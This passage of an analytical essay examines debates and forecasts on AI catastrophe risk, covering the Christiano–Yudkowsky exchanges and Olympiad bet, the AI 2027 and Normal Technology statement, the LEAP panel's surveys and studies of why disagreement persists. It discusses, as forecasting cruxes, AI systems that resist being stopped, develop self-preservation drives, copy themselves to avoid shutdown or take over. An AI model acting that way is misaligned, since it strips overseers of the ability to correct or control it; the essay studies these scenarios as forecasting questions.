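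They first listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity, and struck out any that one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their minds when shown evidence. They then looked for pairs of political claims that would be fair to both sides. One pair was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants rated how accurate a claim was from 0 to 100, read some evidence for it and rated it again. A colleague with no published stake in the dispute analysed the answers of 6,181 people.

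In the first of two studies, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less. The whole team accepts these numbers, but Bowes and colleagues expect some scholars to read them as evidence that conservatives are more rigid and others as evidence that there is no real difference between the two groups.

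The team chose not to agree in advance on how large a difference would count, because any exact cutoff would be arbitrary. That worry is reasonable, but even an arbitrary cutoff of, say, three points would have given them an answer. Without one, the collaboration established how large the difference was but not whether it mattered.

A more recent project by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models to help prepare a study of why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd. The models extracted and organised the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested initial designs for experiments. The researchers refined these into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' own communities. People overestimated most when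 the minority in the picture was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so the models may have contributed nothing to the convergence. They suggest that an AI tool makes such projects easier to start and can seem more impartial than a human organiser. It might not seem more impartial in a dispute about whether AI can be trusted.

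### The conversations of 2021

In the autumn of 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's employer, arranged a series of online conversations about AI risk and published the logs almost unedited. Three of the several participants did most of the talking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks aligning a superhuman AI is so difficult that humanity will probably fail and die. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, and Paul Christiano were less pessimistic.

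Yudkowsky and Ngo debated whether an AI clever enough to be really useful must also be dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that preventing a catastrophe would require a very powerful system that searches through possible futures and picks plans that score well. He thought such a system would by default resist attempts to stop or redirect it. Ngo thought developers might be able to train systems that understand the world far better than people do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

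In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass humans without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that his own view ruled out very little, and that a fairly shallow system might prove a famous conjecture by combining a huge number of memorised patterns with a deep search. He doubted that proving theorems this way had much in common with solving alignment. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and both men can say they had allowed for it.

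Yudkowsky also told Ngo that his estimates had a "predictable bias" because Ngo didn't see what proving theorems has in common with manipulating people. When Ngo asked what they had in common, Yudkowsky said he had tried to explain it to others before without much luck. Ngo thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one very abstract idea, and Yudkowsky replied that this might be how it feels not to understand an abstraction. Soares, who was moderating, ended the session by proposing that Yudkowsky learn to paraphrase this objection to Ngo's satisfaction. Under Kahneman's protocol, that step would have come at the start.

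Christiano and Yudkowsky had a more testable disagreement, about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected AI systems to get steadily better at everything, including AI research. Yudkowsky thought that progress would speed up sharply at some level of ability, as it did when humans became far more capable than other apes. If Christiano was right, researchers would have years to learn from slightly weaker systems before a dangerous one arrived.

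In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that a new result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from only about two hours of play. In the discussion logged in *Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence* (2021), someone estimated that the program needed about a quarter as much practice as the previous method. Paul Christiano pointed out that the field had probably improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was not surprising. Holden Karnofsky, who was following the discussion, asked why it hadn't stopped there. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, and later told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point."

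This is the clearest concession in the logs, but Yudkowsky added that even in a world of sudden jumps, most weeks are quiet. He expected Christiano to win small points most of the time and lose a larger number every year or two. If Christiano gives a 2% chance to a startling jump in any month and Yudkowsky gives 6%, a quiet month is 98/94, or about 1.04, times as likely on Christiano's view, while a jump is three times as likely on Yudkowsky's. About 26 quiet months would cancel out the evidence from one jump, so an onlooker can't learn much from a single example.

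They needed a long list of predictions on which they differed, and they struggled to find any. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in AI. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to point to a future event about which Christiano would have strong opinions, and that his own view was that the future is mostly hard to predict. They tried machine translation and mostly expected the same things. Yudkowsky then suggested disagreeing about the past, and they were soon debating whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an ordinary elephant in a fight. (Christiano thought it would, at least with practice. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered if it was a crux.)

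### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one real difference in their forecasts. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

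Unusually, he wrote down how he would react. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. If none did, the original 25% and 30% would fall only to about 24% and 28%, using the arithmetic that the 2023 organisers applied to their cruxes.

Christiano also worked out how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so a gold is twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, which makes it one bit of evidence in his favour. No gold is 92/84, or about 1.1, times as likely on Christiano's view, which is about an eighth of a bit in his favour. An onlooker who started out trusting them equally would therefore give Yudkowsky's view a probability of two-thirds if an AI won, and Christiano's about 52% if none did.

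In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers. Christiano conceded the bet, although he had been right about the hardest problem. In 2022 he had said that a gold without that problem would shift his views in the same direction as a gold that included it, but somewhat less.

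Even this simple forecast had caused confusion about the deadline. Before the contest, Christiano explained in a comment on the betting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the 2025 Olympiad, while Yudkowsky had written of the ability existing by the end of that year. Christiano would have said 10% for the later deadline. He also admitted that in 2021 he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but had revised this within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He had thought he was most likely to lose to a specialised theorem prover in an easy year, but it was general-purpose language models that achieved gold.

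Neither man appears to have said that the result changed his estimate of the risk. Christiano's warnings in November 2026 are far more alarming than his 2022 figures, but by his own reckoning the medal could account for only about a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares two months after the Olympiad, had little room to become more worried.

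By the time the result arrived, it was also less informative than it had looked in 2021. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that a Google model had already solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad that May, so anyone following closely had seen most of the evidence. Christiano had warned from the start that the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence or with whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. He thought other questions did bear on these, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find one they disagreed on. When the bet resolved, a reader commented on Christiano's post that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

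Some bets are difficult to arrange because they pay out too late. Christiano thought it more likely than Yudkowsky did that, at some point before the world ends, the world economy would double in four years. Christiano was happy to bet on this growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and then the money would be of little use to him.

### Two camps look for a disagreement

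In July 2025, people from two opposing camps spent two days at a workshop trying, without success, to find predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. The *AI 2027* team, which includes Carlsmith's reviewers Kokotajlo and Lifland, expects AI to transform the world within about a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, like electricity. That November, the two camps instead published 11 points of agreement.

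In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet. They agree that it could beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, in 2029. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They think a secret, rapid increase in AI abilities would be dangerous.

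On misalignment, they agree that nobody has solved the problem for current systems, that AI will go on being misaligned on the current path, and that tests will often miss it. People should treat every system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. So the two camps are close on whether AI will be misaligned. They differ on whether people can keep misaligned systems under control, and on much of what happens after 2029:

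| Question | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match top humans at virtually everything? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because it would have to learn from use in the real world |
| When will AI run simple errands reliably? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, slow it down |
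| Can other safeguards work if alignment fails? | For weaker systems, but not for increasingly superhuman ones | They will help people manage the effects of AI |

The statement contains no probabilities of catastrophe, so it can't show whether the workshop moved anyone's credence.

Some of the rows suggest observations that would distinguish between the camps' views. Kapoor and colleagues say that if someone builds and deploys AI of the first kind within ten years, the normal-technology view will have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. But the first test could take until 2035, and nobody has specified how much self-improvement would count. The two camps promised to develop measurements that would show earlier which future is coming, but they don't appear to have published any as of December 2026.

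At least one of their shared predictions already looks doubtful. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but within a year it was solving major open problems in mathematics. This should be more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, since the other camp had agreed "only barely" that the world would look much the same in 2029. But Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that what matters is how fast AI changes ordinary work, and that proving theorems doesn't show it can do everyday tasks such as booking a flight. Because both sides had agreed on the prediction, neither had said what it would conclude if the prediction failed.

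### What the AI disputes lacked

| Dispute | Shared measurement | When the answer comes | Commitment beforehand | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and happiness | Phone reports | Data already existed | To use the same data | Joint conclusion |
| Consciousness | Brain recordings | Within a few years | Conflicting predictions | Both sides kept their theories |
| Political rigidity | Response to evidence | Within a year or so | The measure, but no cutoff | Agreement on the numbers only |
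| Minority faces | Two experiments | Soon after the design | Registered designs | Confidence converged |
| Olympiad gold | Contest score | Within four years | Both forecasts and Christiano's planned updates | Christiano conceded, with no known change on risk |
| 2025 statement | None yet | Mostly after 2029 | None on a specific test | Shared list of agreements |

The Olympiad bet had a shared measurement, a fairly near date and an unusually precise commitment, but it barely affected the larger dispute because it wasn't closely connected to the disputed claim. Kahneman and Killingsworth could look at the very curve they were arguing about, whereas an AI winning a gold medal is several steps removed from whether AI will kill everyone. The consciousness researchers had the same problem to a lesser degree.

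*There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a proposal on an online forum, warned that both sides might rely so heavily on thought experiments that they would have too little evidence to resolve anything. The 22 participants in the 2023 study later had much the same problem.

Opponents who lack a strong test could use many weak ones instead, if they could find enough. After about two months of conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano had found one question to bet on. An onlooker who began by trusting them equally would need seven independent results as informative as the Olympiad gold, all favouring the same man, to be 99% sure whose view of AI progress was better.

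## The panel that has been asked again since 2025

A standing panel can produce many more predictions than two opponents looking for something to bet on. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same few hundred people a new batch of questions about AI roughly every month, and it can repeat an old question to see who has changed their mind. By spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about how much AI will change the world by 2040. But the institute appears to have asked them about a global catastrophe only once, and a small pilot study suggests that the two groups still disagree greatly about disasters.

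### How the panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) launched with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. This group is larger than the 2022 tournament's 32 AI specialists, but many of its members study the effects of AI rather than the technology itself.

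Most surveys have a theme, such as science or security, and panel members give forecasts and write down their reasons. According to the launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, whereas the median sceptic in the 2023 study spent 80 hours. After each survey, the institute publishes a summary of the forecasts and reasons, which members can read or ignore. They don't have to answer anyone who disagrees with them.

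LEAP is therefore better at measuring changes of mind than at causing them. Earlier surveys of AI researchers couldn't measure such changes well, because the median might shift when different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers may have been responding to progress, or they may have still been expecting such AI in 15 to 25 years, as researchers long had. The review suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly could help separate real changes of mind from noise and show who responds best to new evidence.

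Some of that evidence has already arrived. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The median estimate for a solution by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less. AI appears to have solved one about a year after the survey closed. A solution by 2040 is 2.7 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%, and the early date, 14 years before 2040, probably counts further against the experts who gave low estimates. But this result is about capabilities, so it has the same limits as the seed questions about capabilities.

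### The question about 2040

In the summer of 2025 the institute asked panel members to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards, a technology of the decade, are at level 7, electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panel members spread their probability over the levels, and the institute calculated each person's expected level, the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 raises the expected level by 0.2.

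The institute asked the same question again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters moved further. On two related questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Assuming that most of the panel will someday agree that artificial general intelligence exists, the median superforecaster expects that agreement by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour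 software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. Both groups expected the best model to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and one model had already reached just over three hours before the survey closed in May.

Individual forecasts changed more than the averages show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more than that. No obvious news in those nine months explains why so many people would expect much less of AI. Some may have had good reasons, but others probably read the scale differently the second time. If such noise pushes as many people up as down, only about 4% of the group made a large upward move that noise doesn't explain. The rise in the averages could still reflect many smaller changes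 of mind.

The averages compare the same people, so changes in who answered can't explain that rise. But about a third of the 399 experts and superforecasters at the launch are missing from the comparison, which could distort the rise somewhat if those who stayed are the ones who find AI most impressive.

Panel members may also have read one another's reasons. If they had simply drifted towards the middle, as Dalkey's students partly did, the experts' estimates should have fallen while the superforecasters' rose. Both groups' estimates rose, which fits better with both reacting to the same events. The superforecasters could still have deferred to the experts without the experts deferring to them, and the institute had no comparison group without access to the published results. The public's estimates barely moved over the same nine months, but presumably most of the public followed AI less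 closely. Events are therefore the most likely explanation, though the design can't rule out the others.

Even a consensus on this scale would settle little about misalignment, because the scale measures the size of a change, not whether it is good. A forecaster who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to take over the world could both answer 9. The averages also don't show whether individual experts moved closer to one another. Experts disagree with their own colleagues at least as much as with other groups. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on its early questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance.

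### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

In the survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the same death toll as in the 2022 tournament. Members answered for the world as they expect it to be, and also for worlds in which AI progress to 2030 is slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

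| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in the tournament gave 12% for 2100, more than twice the new overall figure. This difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the groups and the questions were different. The 2022 median came from about 30 specialists after months of argument, while the 2026 panel includes economists and policy researchers who answered a whole survey in perhaps an hour. The tournament's organisers also found that 42% of their experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament counted harm from AI by any route, while the newer survey asked about harm "directly caused" by AI, which some people may think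 excludes some of those routes.

The two expert medians for 2030 are almost identical, at 0.35% in 2022 and 0.3% in 2026. But the 2022 forecasts covered more than eight years and the 2026 forecasts about four and a half, so the implied risk per year was about one and a half times as high in 2026.

The institute's summary gives no catastrophe medians for the panel's superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether their estimate has changed from the 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that superforecasters gave in the tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that those superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, almost twice that of an AI one. In 2026 the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid.

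The institute did publish both groups' answers about smaller disasters, and the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. Both groups thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. A forecaster can expect several such events and still think that none will ever kill a tenth of humanity.

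Some panel members argued that such accidents would make the larger disaster less likely, because governments would step in after the first warnings. Sceptics made a similar argument in 2023 with their comparison to an immune system. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because both models were already on the market, but it was the kind of reaction the sceptics had predicted.

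The following survey, apparently the latest with published results as of December 2026, covered the benefits of AI under the same scenarios. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Rapid progress would also cut yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 to 500,000, from 1.65 million under slow progress. So the scenario in which experts see a 10% risk of catastrophe is also the one with an extra decade of life. (They expected people to be hardly any more satisfied with it.)

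### How fast AI advances and what follows

Forecasts for separate scenarios make it possible to measure how much of a disagreement is about which scenario will happen and how much is about the consequences. Suppose a worried forecaster thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. A sceptic thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and puts the risks at 0.5% and 0.1%. Their overall estimates are 6.8% and 0.18%, a ratio of about 38. Adopting the worried forecaster's view of speed alone would raise the sceptic's estimate to only 0.34%, a factor of about 1.9. Adopting the worried forecaster's view of the consequences alone would raise it to 3.6%, a factor of 20.

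In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030 were, and how each would affect American growth and employment. The average economist thought moderate or rapid progress 61% likely, but most economists expected the economy to stay close to its historical path. If progress was rapid, economists forecast yearly growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their forecasts also varied much more under that assumption.

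Karger and colleagues then found that most of the variance in the long-run forecasts came from different expectations within each scenario rather than from different probabilities for the scenarios. This contradicts a view they attribute to Cunningham (2025), that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

For distant dates, the method probably overstates how much forecasters disagree about AI's effects rather than its speed, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists could agree that progress to 2030 will be slow but disagree about whether it will speed up sharply in 2040. Their forecasts for 2050 would differ because of speed, but the calculation would count this as a disagreement about effects. The same problem affects the panel's catastrophe forecasts for 2100, because the scenarios don't specify the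 last 70 years of progress.

A pilot study from August 2025 covered shorter periods and came closer to the dispute about catastrophe. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would speed up at least threefold before 2029. At three times the speed, the progress made in the six years from 2018 to 2024 would take two years, counting both larger computers and better algorithms. The two organizations also asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19.

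| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up | 20% | 8% | 2.9 |
| Threefold speed-up, if AI outdoes human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 1.2 |
| Each of the extreme events | over 18% | under 0.5% | over 40 |

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do month-long research projects as well as people would resolve most of the disagreement about speed. That seems right if AI can do them, but a negative result could widen the gap between the groups. The experts' median hardly moves in the table, so nearly all the convergence comes from the superforecasters. For example, a superforecaster at 8% who gives AI a 30% chance of passing, and would move to 18% if it did, should drop to about 3.7% if it fails. An expert with the medians in the table and the same 30% would stay near 20%, so the gap would grow from 12 percentage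 points to about 16.

The two groups still disagreed about the extreme events when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up. Both raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' estimates stayed tiny. The superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention, much as the sceptics did in 2023.

However, the two groups may have imagined different things when they considered a threefold speed-up. The experts generally took it to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. Some of the apparent disagreement about consequences may therefore be about what the faster progress would produce. The medians are also fragile, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. METR treats the medians only as suggestive. But sampling alone is unlikely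 to explain a gap of more than fortyfold, and the gap appears at the same step as in the 2022 tournament.

### Criticism of the scenarios

Conditional forecasts depend on the quality of their scenarios, and a problem with the panel's scenarios emerged almost immediately. In its launch report, the institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030. But the experts had been predicting what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post by a writer called titotal, argues that this is a prediction of how a vote will split, which gives little information about how probable rapid progress is.

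The expected share of votes for a scenario can differ greatly from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" because a minority always sees AI that way. Another might see a 23% chance of a change so obvious that everybody votes for "rapid", and otherwise expect no such votes. Both expect an average vote share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". By December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking their respondents for the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

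Good Judgment made a different complaint about a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post left out nuances from the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the survey's question, but its complaint is a reason to read the panel's headline numbers alongside the written reasons.

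Critics also objected that the slow scenario isn't slow, because in it AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. One critic thought this was close to artificial general intelligence. A member of the institute's team replied that people only had to choose the scenario that matched best, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already come true. If so, when the panel estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow progress, some members were imagining that AI would hardly improve before 2030, and others that it would advance for years.

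## Why the gap persisted across the cases

Experts and superforecasters on the standing panel came much closer to agreeing on how much AI will change the world by 2040, although they were not required to argue. The sides moved much less in the two studies where people argued about catastrophe for weeks or months.

| Project | Who took part | Did they argue? | Could they soon be proved wrong? | Change in credences |
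|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 169 experts and superforecasters | In writing, for months | Not about extinction | AI experts 6% to 3%, superforecasters 0.5% to 0.38% |
| 2023 exchange | 11 concerned, 11 sceptical | In writing and on calls, for eight weeks | Not about catastrophe, but about most cruxes by 2030 | Concerned 25% to 20%, sceptics 0.10% to 0.12% |
| Carlsmith's argument | Carlsmith, 12 reviewers, 21 superforecasters | Reviews and replies; superforecasters among themselves | No, the date was 2070 | Reviewers answered only once |
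| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Two researchers and a few others | Online, for about two months | On one bet | None reported on risk |
| *AI 2027* and *Normal Technology* | Two teams of authors | At a two-day workshop | Mostly after 2029 | No probabilities of catastrophe |
| Delphi study | 272 experts | Through anonymous comments | In principle, by 2030 | Unpublished |
| Standing panel | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | No, but they could read summaries | Yes, on many questions | Gap on AI's impact halved; catastrophe apparently asked about once |

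Only the tournament and the 2023 exchange measured both sides' probability estimates for an AI catastrophe before and after deliberation, so any explanation depends heavily on them. In each, the ratio between the two sides' odds fell by a little over a third. But the two results are not independent, because the same institute ran both and chose the 2023 sceptics from the tournament's participants, partly for their low forecasts.

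### Too little engagement

Some tournament participants were unimpressed by the debate. They saw teammates give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One superforecaster thought many others were dismissing recent AI progress as hype, and couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why that view might be wrong. The same person felt that discussion had sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, with everyone's attention spread over too many questions.

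The 2023 exchange fixed most of these problems. Its participants focused on one dispute, spoke in moderated calls and could summarise many of each other's arguments, but the ratio between their odds fell by about the same proportion as in the tournament. Better engagement therefore had no visible effect on convergence, although comparing two studies with different participants can't rule out a small effect.

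Ignorance of the arguments could still matter among the many AI researchers who have never joined such a study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well.

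People who knew less about safety research also tended to worry less. The survey asked about the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

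The survey is weak evidence for that, though it may be true. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey, know the vocabulary and worry about AI professionally, so they may account for much of the correlation. Only about one in ten recipients answered the survey, and it measured agreement with nine statements rather than probabilities of catastrophe.

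Field also tested whether reading could change people's minds. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. There was no statistically significant difference in how much more worried people became after reading the warnings rather than the article. But only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes.

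The 2023 sceptics are a much better test of whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement. They had studied the case for concern before the debate began, and some listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for worrying. Their median forecast was still 0.12%. Unfamiliarity can't explain their continued scepticism, though it may explain some of the indifference among AI researchers at large.

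### Different starting points

The 2023 sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Field found a similar division among the survey's respondents. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems won't have their own goals, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent, more like a species than a piece of software, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

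Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found much the same split in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break down what the guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. They then used the models to compare optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers, in 9,182 pairs, and to identify the premises on which each pair conflicted. They also used them to identify the root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two arguments.

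| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

(Definitions make up the rest.)

Causal claims and forecasts made up a much larger share of the speakers' disagreements than of their premises, while facts and values made up a smaller share. Koçak and colleagues describe the central causal dispute as one between design and emergence. Some optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because it is engineered rather than evolved. Pessimists thought AI development produces results beyond what its makers can foresee or control. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable,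 but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AI systems could help people recover from a bad one.

An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement about moral values in this debate. In the newer figures, values account for a small share of the disagreements. The true share could be larger, because people often leave their values unstated and the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were classified. The shares also count disagreements without measuring how much each one matters. Values account for part of the difference between Carlsmith and the superforecasters over his last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe.

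A forum debate, a survey and a set of interviews all show a similar division, so one study's methods are unlikely to have produced it. But this evidence is not entirely independent, because people on podcasts and in forecasting studies draw on the same public debate and repeat each other's arguments.

Starting points like these amount to different priors, but Aumann's theorem assumes that people share the same priors. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about decisions that any one member of a group can make alone, calls that assumption problematic. Different priors explain why the two sides began far apart and why evidence they interpreted in the same way left the ratio between their odds unchanged.

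This explanation is a little too convenient, because it could fit almost any lasting dispute. Specialists in the tournament also gave higher estimates of extinction risk than the superforecasters did for nuclear weapons (about seven times as high) and engineered pathogens (a hundred times as high). Views about the nature of AI can't account for those gaps, so something more general probably contributes to the gap on AI too.

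### Different standards for theory

The concerned participants in 2023 gave more weight to theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. This difference helps explain why the two groups had such different cruxes. If it were the main cause of the disagreement, though, the right demonstration should move the sceptics most of the way to the concerned group's view.

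In one of their study's quick questions, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields pursuing the goals that instrumental convergence predicts. The median sceptic thought this 14% likely, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.15% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk would be 21% either way. Ume, in the concerned group, thought the behaviour "not very difficult to demonstrate". Gus, a sceptic, said it would only mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own.

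Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the question was badly worded, since both groups thought instrumental convergence was important. The sceptics would have reacted more strongly to a positive answer on the study's best shared crux, which was about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even with that answer, the medians would have been 1% for the sceptics and 25% for the other group, so most of the gap would have remained.

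The sceptics relied on theory too. They expected governments to respond strongly once AI began to do harm, which is a prediction about a situation nobody has been in. So their low forecasts can't come only from distrust of theory, and some of the dispute must be about which theories to trust.

### Slow feedback

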